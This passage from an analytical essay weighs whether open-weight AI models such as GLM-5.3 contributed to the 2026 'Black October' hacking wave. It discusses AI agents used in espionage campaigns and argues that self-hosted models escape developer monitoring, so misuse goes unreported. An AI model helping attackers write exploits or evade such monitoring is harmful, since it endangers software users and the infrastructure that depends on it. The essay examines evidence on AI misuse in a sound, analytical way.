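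*PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network* (Corvin, 2026) reports 24 compromised firewalls and attacks on targets in four countries. The much larger disruption to websites came mostly from deliberate shutdowns. *PHP2Shell was exploited before the patch shipped* (Dowling, 2026) says that 32 British government services went offline, mainly as a precaution while staff installed the fix. *PHP2Shell* (Popular AI, 2026) also warns against taking the downtime as proof of hacking.

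Calif and Wiz would still have found PHP2Shell without open-weight models. Attackers later turned leaked details and published fixes into working attacks, and they could have used open-weight models to do it. GLM-5.3's weights had been public since August, and Epoch AI's Firefox study showed that the model can do this kind of work. But none of these reports identifies any model used by the attackers.

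An attack's speed is not enough to show that the attackers used an open-weight model. Attackers exploited another GitLab flaw a day after its disclosure in September, according to *GitLab Vulnerability Exploited One Day After Disclosure* (Arghire, 2026). A skilled person with a public description of a flaw can sometimes work that fast. The details of PHP2Shell had also leaked before the fix, so the attackers had more time than the official dates suggest.

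An attacker probed the GitLab server of Alpine Linux, a widely used operating system, a week after the first October fix. The project had installed the wrong GitLab update. The Hacker News' *Attacker Tried to Exploit Alpine Linux's GitLab via CVSS 10.0 Flaw* (2026) reports that Alpine found no evidence of a successful break-in. But some of the logs were gone, and a successful attack would have left no trace in the web logs. Alpine could not be sure, so it rebuilt the whole server. If a victim cannot tell whether an attack worked, it is unlikely to learn which model, if any, helped to write it.

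### Lambert's second thoughts

A few weeks before Black October, Lambert had argued that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Anthropic had accidentally released Mythos Preview's weights in April. He expected security incidents to increase faster, but not a sudden new level of danger. He cited GLM-5.3, which he considered comparable to Mythos Preview. More than a month after its weights came out, he saw little public sign that much had changed.

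Lambert (2026) returned to the claim on 30 October in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*. He writes that he largely stands by it but is "nervous about it". He is no longer sure that "fine" is the right word for the coming change in how the industry works with software, which he describes as expensive and forced. He thinks the word suits people who, like him, already expected a difficult period, but understates the change for those who did not. He also gives more credit to the AI safety researchers who predicted a period of instability without predicting catastrophe.

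Lambert still objects to the strongest warnings. The podcast host Rob Wiblin said in April that it would be "an actual disaster" if criminals or hostile states got Mythos Preview. Lambert distinguishes between technology companies having to work much harder, which he saw in October, and public infrastructure failing, which he did not. He also points to Epoch AI's Firefox attack as a reminder that an exploit is only one step towards harm.

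Black October neither refutes nor confirms his earlier claim. The researchers who found PHP2Shell used closed models and reported the flaws for repair, so the wave did not result from an open-weight release. But GLM-5.3's quiet first month is also a poor guide to what would have happened if Mythos Preview had been released with open weights in April. By the time GLM-5.3's weights came out, defenders had been using Mythos Preview for almost five months, and Mozilla alone had fixed hundreds of flaws that would still have been open in April.

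His argument also relies on the absence of reported attacks, which is the weakest part of the record.

### Why few known cases is weak evidence

Anthropic could describe the 2025 espionage campaign in detail because the attackers' requests passed through its servers. It says it can see only how people use Claude. OpenAI likewise found the account it linked to the DeepSeek campaign before Unit 42 shared its findings. When attackers run an open-weight model on their own computers, no developer receives their requests, so no developer can monitor them or publish a report about them.

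Investigators then depend on luck or on the attackers' mistakes, so their accounts would not include a more careful attacker. Unit 42 learned of the DeepSeek campaign because the agent accidentally made its owner's files public. Dream found an online archive of almost 1,400 files from the Taiwan operation. Trend Micro describes a group that compromised six Mexican government bodies around New Year 2026 with an AI agent's help, based partly on leaked conversations.

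Suppose developers of closed models detect and publish 20% of the serious attacks that use their models, while only 2% of attacks with self-hosted models become known. If there were 50 attacks of each kind, the public would hear of ten with closed models and one with a self-hosted model. Closed models would appear to be used in ten times as many attacks, even though the real numbers were equal.

Hearing of no cases at all would also prove little. If each of the 50 self-hosted attacks has a 2% chance of becoming known, the chance that all of them stay hidden is

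$$0.98^{50} \approx 36\%$$

Someone who began by thinking that no attacks and 50 attacks were equally likely should still give 50 attacks a 27% chance after hearing of none. With 500 attacks, the chance of hearing of none would be less than one in 20,000. The detection rates are invented, and the calculation assumes that each attack becomes known independently of the others. Hearing of no attacks is therefore much stronger evidence against hundreds of attacks than against a few dozen. This supports Lambert's claim that GLM-5.3 caused no sudden disaster, but not a claim that attackers have not used it.

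Self-hosting leaves some traces, because many attackers would have to rent hardware for the largest models, and the rental company would have their payment records even if it never saw their requests. An attacker who uses a hosted open-weight model, as in the DeepSeek campaign, is as visible to the company running the model as a Claude user is to Anthropic. Unit 42 reports that OpenAI acted in that case but mentions no action by DeepSeek.

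There is also a bias in the other direction, because Dream and Palo Alto Networks sell protection against AI-driven attacks and benefit when such attacks make news. TechRadar wrote that "the scariest part" of the Taiwan operation was that it was open source, although nobody had identified the model.

### Two rising curves

Lambert's article includes a graph of the number of known software vulnerabilities, which he describes as rising exponentially. The graph doesn't show that open-weight models contributed to the rise, because almost any two things that grow over the same years will look related. Open-weight models did become much better at hacking over that period, but closed models were improving too, and companies were spending more on searching for flaws.

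The count also doesn't measure attacks, because a flaw usually enters it when someone reports it, often so that the software's maker can fix it. Project Glasswing's partners found thousands of flaws this way with a closed model. Z.ai's GLM models also found flaws, including more than 1,000 that Axios reports as critical or high in severity. Open-weight progress raised the count in Z.ai's case, but because defenders used the models to look for flaws to repair.

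Risk can fall while the number of flaws found each year rises. As an invented example, suppose the world's software contains 100,000 hidden flaws and gains no new ones, and researchers find and fix 2,000 in one year and 10,000 in the next. The annual count rises fivefold, while the number left for attackers falls from 98,000 to 88,000. Risk could still rise temporarily if users install the fixes slowly.

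To show that open-weight models cause attacks, researchers would need a count of flaws that attackers actually exploit, with the date of each first attack. They could then compare the months before and after a major release. Suppose attacks that need a difficult new exploit, the skill in which GLM-5.3 improved most, rose from 10 to 20 a month after its weights came out, while simple password attacks rose from 100 to 130. If both would otherwise have grown by the same 30%, the first group should have reached only 13, which leaves seven attacks a month to explain. (These numbers are invented too.)

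Even then, a closed model released at about the same time could be responsible, so researchers would need information about the models used as well as the dates. Vulnerability reports could state which model helped to find each flaw. Investigators could record any model files or agent logs they recover from a random sample of break-ins, not only from those where an attacker was careless. Hosting companies could help establish how many attackers rent hardware to run large models. Researchers could also repeat the recovered tasks in isolation with an older open-weight model, a closed model with its safeguards on, and ordinary tools. If only the recent open-weight model succeeded, that would be direct evidence that its release made the attack possible.
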